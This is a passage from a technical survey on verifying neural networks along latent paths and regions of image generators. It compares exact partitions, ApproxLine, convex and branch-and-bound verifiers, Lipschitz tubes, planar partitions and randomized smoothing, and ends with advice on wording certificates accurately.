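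The running times are stronger evidence. Together with the 2020 MNIST test, they show that two research groups got exact results on digit generators with modest computation.

**Shares of a path for faces.** For faces of 64 by 64 pixels, Yuan and colleagues used GenProve, the successor to ApproxLine. The network under test receives two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The test changes one photograph along a latent direction and bounds the share of the path on which the decision stays the same. Over 100 pairs, the results were:

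| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the face | 97.6% | 100% | 2.4 points |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% | 3.1 points |
| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% | 4.9 points |
| Eyes (opened, closed or with glasses) | 60.3% | 69.7% | 9.4 points |

GenProve's bounds are tight enough to show that changes around the eyes disturb this network most. But they are at least 12 times as wide as ApproxLine's bounds in 2020, which averaged less than 0.2 points wide. The two methods were tested on different networks, so this doesn't show that GenProve is less precise.

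Part of the interval's width may come from how Yuan and colleagues compute the bounds. Their formula does not split segments at the decision threshold, so each segment that crosses it widens the interval by that segment's full weight. With thousands of short segments, this effect would be small, and most of the width would then have to come from the boxes.

The paper also describes a segment's weight as its length divided by the total length. This would be wrong for segments in the network's output, whose weights can't be calculated from their lengths, but the wording may just be loose.

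**Rain and fog.** The third verifier, AI², propagates convex sets. Yuan and colleagues applied it to 500 road scenes of 256 by 128 pixels to check whether a driving network keeps its steering decision as a generator adds rain or fog. The table shows how often the proof succeeded.

| Strength of the weather filter | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

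A convex method can prove a lot about generated images, even though the convex methods of 2020 proved nothing on faces. One likely reason is that averaging a clear scene and a foggy one gives what looks like a scene in light fog, whereas averaging a left-facing and a right-facing head gives a double exposure. The extra images in the convex hull therefore do little harm in the fog case. The success rate falls as the path gets longer. The relaxation may be the cause, but heavy fog may also really change the steering decision, and AI² provides no way to distinguish the two.

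In a final experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared all types of image change on a ResNet, a larger face-recognition network. They matched the changes by the average difference in the pixels that changed. Style changes and local changes, such as closing the eyes, were more likely to alter the network's decision than rotations or shifts.

### Current verifiers on networks with a generator

The 2020 comparison included no verifier that uses branch-and-bound, the technique behind today's leading tools. Kaulen and colleagues report two 2025 benchmarks that combine an image generator with a second network.

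The first, cGAN, is the road-scene benchmark described earlier. Its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain a vision transformer, which ExactLine cannot partition. Of the 21 properties, 9 were true and 12 false.

| Tool | Correct "true" answers | Correct "false" answers | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9 | 12 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 9 | 12 | 100% |
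| PyRAT | 9 | 12 | 100% |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 90.5% |
| nnenum | 7 | 10 | 81.0% |
| NNV | 5 | 11 | 76.2% |

A perfect score on this benchmark includes only nine proofs, since one counterexample image is enough to disprove a false property. SobolBox bases its nine "true" answers on samples, so they are not proofs. It did well on this benchmark, but across the competition's main track it had 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. That number rose to 437 when the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. Sampling evidently remains risky where violations are rare or very slight.

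The second benchmark, LinearizeNN, involves an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables that range from −0.8 to 0.8, and a controller then sets the steering. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 properties, 59 of which were true. Five of those six rely on proofs rather than samples, so convex relaxation combined with splitting can handle a generator over a four-dimensional region, at least for networks of about 200,000 parameters.

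The cGAN and MetaRoom benchmarks cover only small input ranges, so they don't test analysis of long paths. Each MetaRoom case starts from a one-dimensional camera movement, such as a rotation of 0.00025°, and represents the resulting images as a box of pixel values. The best tools solve 99 or 100 of the 100 cases. If each case covers 0.00025° in each direction, a 30° turn would take 60,000 cases.

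The 2020 ranking therefore holds only in part. Single-pass convex methods should still fail on a path from one side of a face to the other, because their problem is geometric and faster hardware doesn't remove it. Convex methods that split have succeeded on generators, which makes them serious competitors to ApproxLine, but it isn't known which is faster on a long path. Whether exact analysis or ApproxLine ranks higher depends on memory, and most tools in the 2025 competition ran on cards with 24 gigabytes, twice as much as in 2020.

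The generator's final layer also affects the ranking. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 work, points out that modern generators usually end in a sigmoid or tanh, so most methods for verifying generative models do not apply to them. The 2020 decoders did not have such a layer, and Yuan and colleagues replaced it in the generators they analyzed exactly. For an unmodified generator, a tool such as α,β-CROWN, which supports both functions, has a clear advantage over ExactLine.

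*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) still encloses a generator's output in a box. It studies a communication system in which a generator produces hostile noise. Its framework, VSCAN, computes a lower and an upper bound for each noise value, then searches the resulting box for noise that makes the receiving network fail. The box also includes noise that the generator cannot produce, which is the same imprecision that made the box fail in the two-pixel example. VSCAN therefore checks each counterexample against the generator and discards the spurious ones.

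A fair new comparison could use the test design from *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). That test increases the size of a latent change from zero in steps of 0.02 until the verifier can no longer decide within 20 minutes whether the property holds, and the score is the largest change certified. The three verifiers tested ranged from a single pass with linear bounds to a method that tightens its bounds on sigmoids wherever they produce a false counterexample.

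On latent paths, this design would show how far each method gets before it fails, whereas the 2020 scoring recorded only a width of 1. It would also show whether splitting keeps up with ApproxLine as the path gets longer. VNN-COMP, the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, accepts outside benchmark proposals. A latent path would fit its format as a network with a single input, α, between 0 and 1.

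## What a certified path leaves unchecked and how to widen it

A certificate for a segment covers only the codes on it, not the codes beside it, other paths between the same two endpoints, or small pixel changes to the images on the path. In a latent space with two or more dimensions, a segment has no volume, so a code drawn at random from a normal distribution has probability zero of landing on it.

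A failure can lie very close to a certified path. In the loan example, the exact partition proves that the premium z₂ never exceeds its starting value of 4 on the line from age 20 and $30,000 to age 30 and $50,000. At age 21, the forecast income is $32,000 and the premium is 3.4. If the applicant earns $31,500 instead, which is off the line, the premium is 4.05 and exceeds the starting value.

Real changes in a scene also tend to move the code off the segment. Hanspal and Lomuscio took images of an object in a series of poses, joined the codes of the two most extreme poses with a segment, and measured how far the codes of the intermediate poses were from it. They divided each distance by the square root of the number of entries in the code. The results were low for most series compared with an untrained baseline, but even a value of 0.3 on this scale means that a code with 32 entries is 1.7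 away from the segment, and a proof about the segment doesn't cover it.

### When a path is the whole question

Sometimes a single number determines the input. A photo editor might have a slider that moves a stored code along a fixed direction, so the user can reach only the codes on one segment for a given photograph. In the aircraft example, someone may want to know how the advice changes with the intruder's distance in a head-on encounter where everything else stays fixed. Integrated gradients are an even clearer case because they are defined as an integral along a line.

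One violation on a segment also disproves the property for every region that contains the segment. Comparing two decoders on the same set of test paths doesn't require either one to be correct anywhere else.

One certified path does not show that the detector gives the same answer whenever a person turns their head. Lighting and expression vary between photographs, and the same turn starts from a different code for each person. Supporting the general claim requires a larger set of codes, and there are several ways to get one.

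### A tube around the path

Suppose the detector's score is at least m everywhere on the path and changes by at most L (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance in latent space. Then every code less than m/L from the path also has a positive score, so the certificate extends to a tube of radius m/L around the path. With m = 0.5 and L = 20, the radius is 0.025.

In the loan example, the weaker claim that the premium stays at or below 5 has its smallest margin, 1, at age 20. The premium changes by at most √(2² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.39 per unit of distance, so the radius is 1/2.39 ≈ 0.42. This covers anyone whose income is within $420 of the forecast for their age.

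A tube can also extend a certificate to a nearby curve. Sixteen chords deviate from the spherical arc described earlier by at most 0.007, so tubes of radius 0.025 around them contain the whole arc. Eight chords are too few for that radius because they deviate by up to 0.027.

Tubes cannot fill a latent space, though. To cover a 32-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, run all the tubes parallel to one edge. A tube with a half-width of 0.025 covers a width of 0.05 in each of the other 31 directions, so each direction needs 20 tubes, and the total is

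20³¹ ≈ 2 × 10⁴⁰.

This count assumes that distance means the largest change in any single entry, which gives the tubes square cross-sections. With Euclidean distance the tubes are round, and covering the cube takes more than 10⁵⁴ of them.

The tube also disappears wherever the score reaches zero. If the detector's answer changes partway along the path, one can choose a margin such as 0.5 and put tubes only around the stretches where the score is at least that high. The exact partition gives the ends of these stretches.

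### Proving a Lipschitz constant

The exact partition gives the full gradient on every piece, including its components in directions off the line. L must be at least as large as the longest of these gradients. L may well be larger, because neurons that don't switch anywhere along the path can switch just beside it.

Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, give a method for computing a proven upper bound on L over a small box of codes:

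1. Enclose the activations of each layer in a zonotope, as ordinary verifiers do.
2. Use these sets to bound the slope of each ReLU. The slope is 1 if the neuron is always active in the box and 0 if it is always inactive. Otherwise it may be either.
3. Run backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients, on a zonotope instead of a single vector.
4. Bound the size of the largest gradient in the final zonotope. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, but a relaxation takes only linear time.

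The method works for sigmoid and tanh layers as well as ReLU. Its bounds for decoders limit the total change over all pixels when no entry of the code changes by more than 1. To get a tube, one also needs to know how much the detector reacts to pixels. Suppose its score changes by at most 0.1 when one pixel changes by 1, and that the margin is 0.5. The average bounds for digit generators then give these half-widths:

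| Generator | Bound for the generator | Half-width of the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected VAE | 681 | 0.007 |
| Convolutional VAE | 875 | 0.006 |
| Large fully connected VAE | 6,560 | 0.0008 |
| Convolutional GAN | 434,000 | 0.00001 |
| Fully connected GAN | 15,500,000 | 0.0000003 |

The bound for the convolutional GAN is useless except for tiny steps. If every entry of the code changes by 0.01, the bound allows a total pixel change of 4,340, but the image has 784 pixels with values between −1 and 1, so the total cannot exceed 1,568. Jordan and Dimakis suggest that the bounds grow with network size both because larger generators are steeper and because the bounds become looser.

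Each of these bounds took between half a second and four seconds to compute. They hold for boxes that extend 0.05 in each direction, so a long path needs a chain of boxes. If the entry that changes most rises by 3 along the path, about 36 boxes are enough for the small VAE and its tube. Analyzing the decoder and detector as one network would probably be better than multiplying two separate bounds, because the two networks' worst cases may not coincide. The method can do this because it also accepts networks with a single output.

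### Many paths

The aircraft map in the previous section combines many exact lines. This works quite well in two dimensions, because the analysis can miss a violation only if it fits between neighbouring lines, and halving the spacing only doubles the number of lines. In 32 dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of lines by 2³¹, or about two billion.

Random paths can support a statistical claim. If someone draws 180 pairs of photographs at random from a collection and proves the property on the path between each pair, then with 99.99% confidence it holds on at least 95% of all such paths. With 100 successful pairs, the share falls to 91% at the same confidence. Each proof covers every code on its path, so it can't miss narrow bands where the property fails, as sampling single points can. The result applies only to pairs drawn in the same way from the same collection, and it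 doesn't identify which other paths fail.

### Exact partitions of a plane

Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool SyReNN extends the exact method from lines to polygons. The input is a convex polygon in a two-dimensional plane of the input space, which the program stores as a list of corners in order. For each neuron of a ReLU layer, it does the following:

1. Compute the neuron's input at every corner of the polygon.
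2. If no two corners have opposite signs, leave the polygon whole.
3. Otherwise, find the two places on the boundary where the input is zero, using the same formula as for a segment.
4. Cut the polygon between these two points, which become corners of both parts.

When no neuron cuts any polygon, the layer is affine on each one. The program applies the layer to the corners and moves on to the next layer. As with segments, it records where each corner lies in the original plane.

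The loan example shows what the second dimension adds. Suppose the applicant's income at age 30 could be anything from $30,000 to $50,000. The possible inputs then form a triangle with corners (20, 30), (30, 50) and (30, 30). The first neuron cuts off the part near (30, 50), and the second neuron cuts that part again, which leaves three polygons:

| Corners (age, income in $1,000) | Premium at these corners |
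|---|---|
| (20, 30), (23.3, 36.7), (30, 48), (30, 30) | 4, 2, 0.6, 24 |
| (23.3, 36.7), (26.7, 43.3), (30, 48.5), (30, 48) | 2, 0, 0, 0.6 |
| (26.7, 43.3), (30, 50), (30, 48.5) | 0, 0, 0 |

The highest premium is 24, for someone who never gets a raise. Cutting the first polygon where the premium equals 4 extends the certificate for the original claim to every forecast of a steady rise that ends at about $45,400 or more.

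For faces, a plane could combine two changes, such as turning the head and adding a smile. A plane could also handle curved paths exactly. The spherical arc between two codes lies in the plane that contains both codes and the origin. If the codes are perpendicular and have equal norms, the triangle with corners e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂ contains the entire arc, so a proof for the triangle covers the arc without any Lipschitz constant.

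### How the cost of a plane grows

A single layer of n neurons cuts a line into at most n + 1 pieces. In a plane, the neurons' boundaries are lines that can cross, so they can form up to n(n + 1)/2 + 1 regions. For 300 neurons, moving from a line to a plane raises the maximum from 301 to 45,151.

The aircraft networks have 300 neurons in several layers. SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 polygons on each of eight planes through one network's input space, taking 10 to 13 seconds per plane. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared it with DeepPoly, a convex verifier. With the plane cut into 625 cells, DeepPoly took 8 to 10 seconds and left most of the interesting area undecided. With 10,000 cells, it took over two minutes and still gave only approximate boundaries. SyReNN can take exponential time in the worst case, but it did not in these tests.

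*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) processes all the neurons of a layer together. Within each existing region, it draws every neuron's boundary as a line, computes the intersections, and finds the smallest closed loops in the resulting graph of edges, which are the new regions. It found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 neurons, but took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, a large image classifier. On a similar classifier, the running time grew in proportion to the area examined, so doubling both sides of a rectangle takes about four times as long.

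Convolutional networks, the usual choice for face decoders, seem especially demanding to analyze. On the same plane through a set of digit images, a fully connected classifier had 318 regions and a convolutional one had 8,814, even though the convolutional one had fewer parameters.

For the face networks from 2020, the angle formula predicted about 49,400 breakpoints on a path between perpendicular codes. A comparable plane would have about 1.2 billion regions if the count is half the square of that number. At the speeds that Humayun and colleagues report, computing them would take between two weeks and 16 years. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests keeping planes small. One could also replace polygons with boxes, as ApproxLine does with segments. This would be sound because a box around a polygon's corners contains the whole polygon.

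Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried the exact method in three or more dimensions, but it was too slow because it had to keep updating a record of each solid's faces, edges and corners. A polygon needs no such record because its ordered corners determine its edges. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) still lists an efficient extension to higher dimensions as future research. Even a three-dimensional slice would have no volume in a 32-dimensional latent space.

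### Regions without the decoder

To cover a region with volume, a verifier has to let every entry of the code vary. Hanspal and Lomuscio reduce the work by leaving the decoder out of the proof. They split a classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and late layers, which turn the features into an answer. They train an invertible network that maps features to latent codes. A verifier can run this network backwards from a set of codes to a set of features and pass those features through the late layers. They need the decoder only for training and for turning counterexamples into images.

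They define three kinds of latent set:

- A **segment** joins the codes of two images.
- An **axis** varies one or more entries that the network has learned to associate with a particular trait, such as rotation.
- A **region** lets every entry vary by up to ε around an image's code.

(The printed formula for a segment gives each entry its own α, which would produce a box. The accompanying text describes a path.)

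The table shows their results for 100 segments on which a gender classifier for small face images should not change its answer when the head flips:

| What the verifier analyzed | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
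| Inverted network and late layers, 32-entry codes | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Inverted network and late layers, 392-entry codes | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The speed-up is large, and the method also proved 92 to 96 of 100 segments on deeper classifiers such as ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. The proof counts are harder to compare across rows because each row has its own latent space, and so its own segments. The proofs in the last two rows also cover less of the classifier.

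Along the axis of an entry trained to represent a trait, the verifier could prove for many images that the answer stays the same over almost the entire range. For other entries, it could prove this only for much smaller changes.

Regions were far harder to certify than segments. With 32-entry codes, the largest ε for which any proofs succeeded was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded at that size. Such a region is a box 0.02 wide, and filling the unit cube would take 50³², or about 2 × 10⁵⁴, of them. Unlike a segment, a region covers every small change to the code, including combinations nobody thought to test.

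The method's proof covers a set of feature vectors, and the early layers may not map a real photograph of an intermediate pose into this set. The classifier's early layers also help define the specification, so it omits any trait that they ignore. However, the set always contains the features of the two original images, whereas a decoder might reproduce those images badly.

Counterexamples need checking for the same reason. On faces, only 34% of them still fooled the classifier after decoding. When Hanspal and Lomuscio started a short search from the counterexamples, they always found a genuine one nearby, usually within about three steps.

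### Regions with few dimensions

Other researchers keep the decoder and reduce the number of latent entries. In the 2025 competition benchmarks, Kaulen and colleagues verify generators over boxes with four or five dimensions. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use eight dimensions. They encode images from a driving simulator and group the codes by steering command. For each command, they sample codes within two standard deviations of the group's mean and take their convex hull. In one example, they use 1,000 samples and expand the hull by 0.05 in every direction. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the decoder and the steering network over this region.

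A hull of this kind describes "images where the car should turn left" more naturally than a box around one code does, but it may contain codes for which another command is correct. If the left-turn codes formed a ring around a group of straight-ahead codes, for example, the hull would contain both. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that the hull cannot contain such codes because every code in it is a weighted average of left-turn codes and the decoder is continuous, but those two facts don't rule them out. A proof may therefore fail because of the hull rather than the steering network.

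To connect the proof to real images, they assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the steering output by no more than a small ε, and they aim for about 1% of the output. Measuring this change on a test set doesn't prove the bound for new images. The construction also depends on having few dimensions. A hull of n points in d dimensions can have on the order of n^(d/2) flat sides, so computing them all is much less realistic in 32 dimensions than in eight.

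### Balls from random noise

Randomized smoothing produces much larger regions by changing the classifier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a latent code many times, decode each noisy code, and let the classifier vote on the results. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the outcome of the vote is the same for every code within a distance of

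R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 0.3, the radius is 0.70. The ball extends in every latent direction, and the formula works for any generator and classifier, including those with attention or tanh layers.

However, the guarantee applies only to the vote. The original classifier may still give a different answer for some codes in the ball, so the deployed system has to decode and classify many noisy codes for each decision. The probabilities are also estimated by sampling, and Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 samples per code and 95% confidence. With ten classes, this limits the radius to about 0.75 when σ = 0.3, even if all the samples agree. For comparison, two independent codes with 32 entries are typically about 8 apart.

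Noise that is equally strong in every direction can push a code far from anything realistic. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) instead adapts the noise to the local shape of the data. In one experiment, it applies noise to learned visual concepts extracted from each photograph. At σ = 0.5, the share of photographs with a correct and certified answer fell to 0% with equal noise but was 63.8% with adapted noise. At σ = 1, it was still 47.2% with adapted noise. The certified regions are larger because they extend mainly in directions in which the data vary, so they don't cover equally large changes in other directions.

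### Small pixel changes

None of these latent regions includes ordinary pixel noise, because a decoder with 32 inputs can produce only a small fraction of possible images. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not replace standard tests of robustness to pixel changes.

A margin provides some protection against pixel changes. In the tube example, the detector's score changes by at most 0.1 when one pixel value changes by 1. If all 12,288 values of a face image may change by up to ε, the score can change by up to 1,229ε. A margin of 0.5 then allows an ε of about 0.0004, roughly a tenth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. To prove more, one can pass short stretches of the path to an ordinary verifier and add the permitted noise to the decoder's output. This takes one verification run per stretch, and the result covers noisy versions of the images along the path but no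 latent codes off the path.

### Choosing a method and wording the result

| Claim | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One number varies and everything else is fixed | Exact partition or ApproxLine | Does not extend beyond the path |
| The same, with slight deviations in the code | Tube with a proven L | Very narrow for steep decoders |
| Two numbers vary | Exact partition of a plane | The number of pieces roughly squares |
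| A few numbers vary over small ranges | Box or polytope with a splitting verifier | Slower for wider ranges and more dimensions |
| Most paths from some collection have the property | Proofs on random paths | Statistical, and failures remain unidentified |
| Every small change to a code is harmless | Region around the code, or smoothing | Tiny regions, or a modified classifier |
| Pixel noise is harmless too | Ordinary verifier on short stretches | Many runs |

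A report on a path certificate should name the two endpoint codes and the exact versions of both networks. "The detector is robust to head rotation" is far too broad. A more accurate wording would be:

> The detector classifies as "bald" every image that this decoder produces from a code on the straight segment between code A and code B. The lowest score on the segment is 0.5. The proof does not cover other codes, real photographs or altered pixels.

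*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that the quality of such a guarantee depends on the quality of the generative model, which is why naming the decoder matters. GCert claims that one segment contains every image of a change. That would justify broader wording, but only under assumptions that are hard to establish for a trained generator.

If a detector answers "no beard" on 83.5% of a mustache path, that figure is a share of one segment under a uniform distribution, so it does not mean that the detector is right for 83.5% of people with mustaches. A tester who reports an average over many paths should also explain how they chose the paths and include the worst result.

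If the certificate includes a tube, the tube's radius is hard to interpret without a scale. The report should state how distance is measured and compare the radius with the distance between the codes of two similar photographs of the same person. For example, a radius of 0.025 is small if that distance is typically 2.
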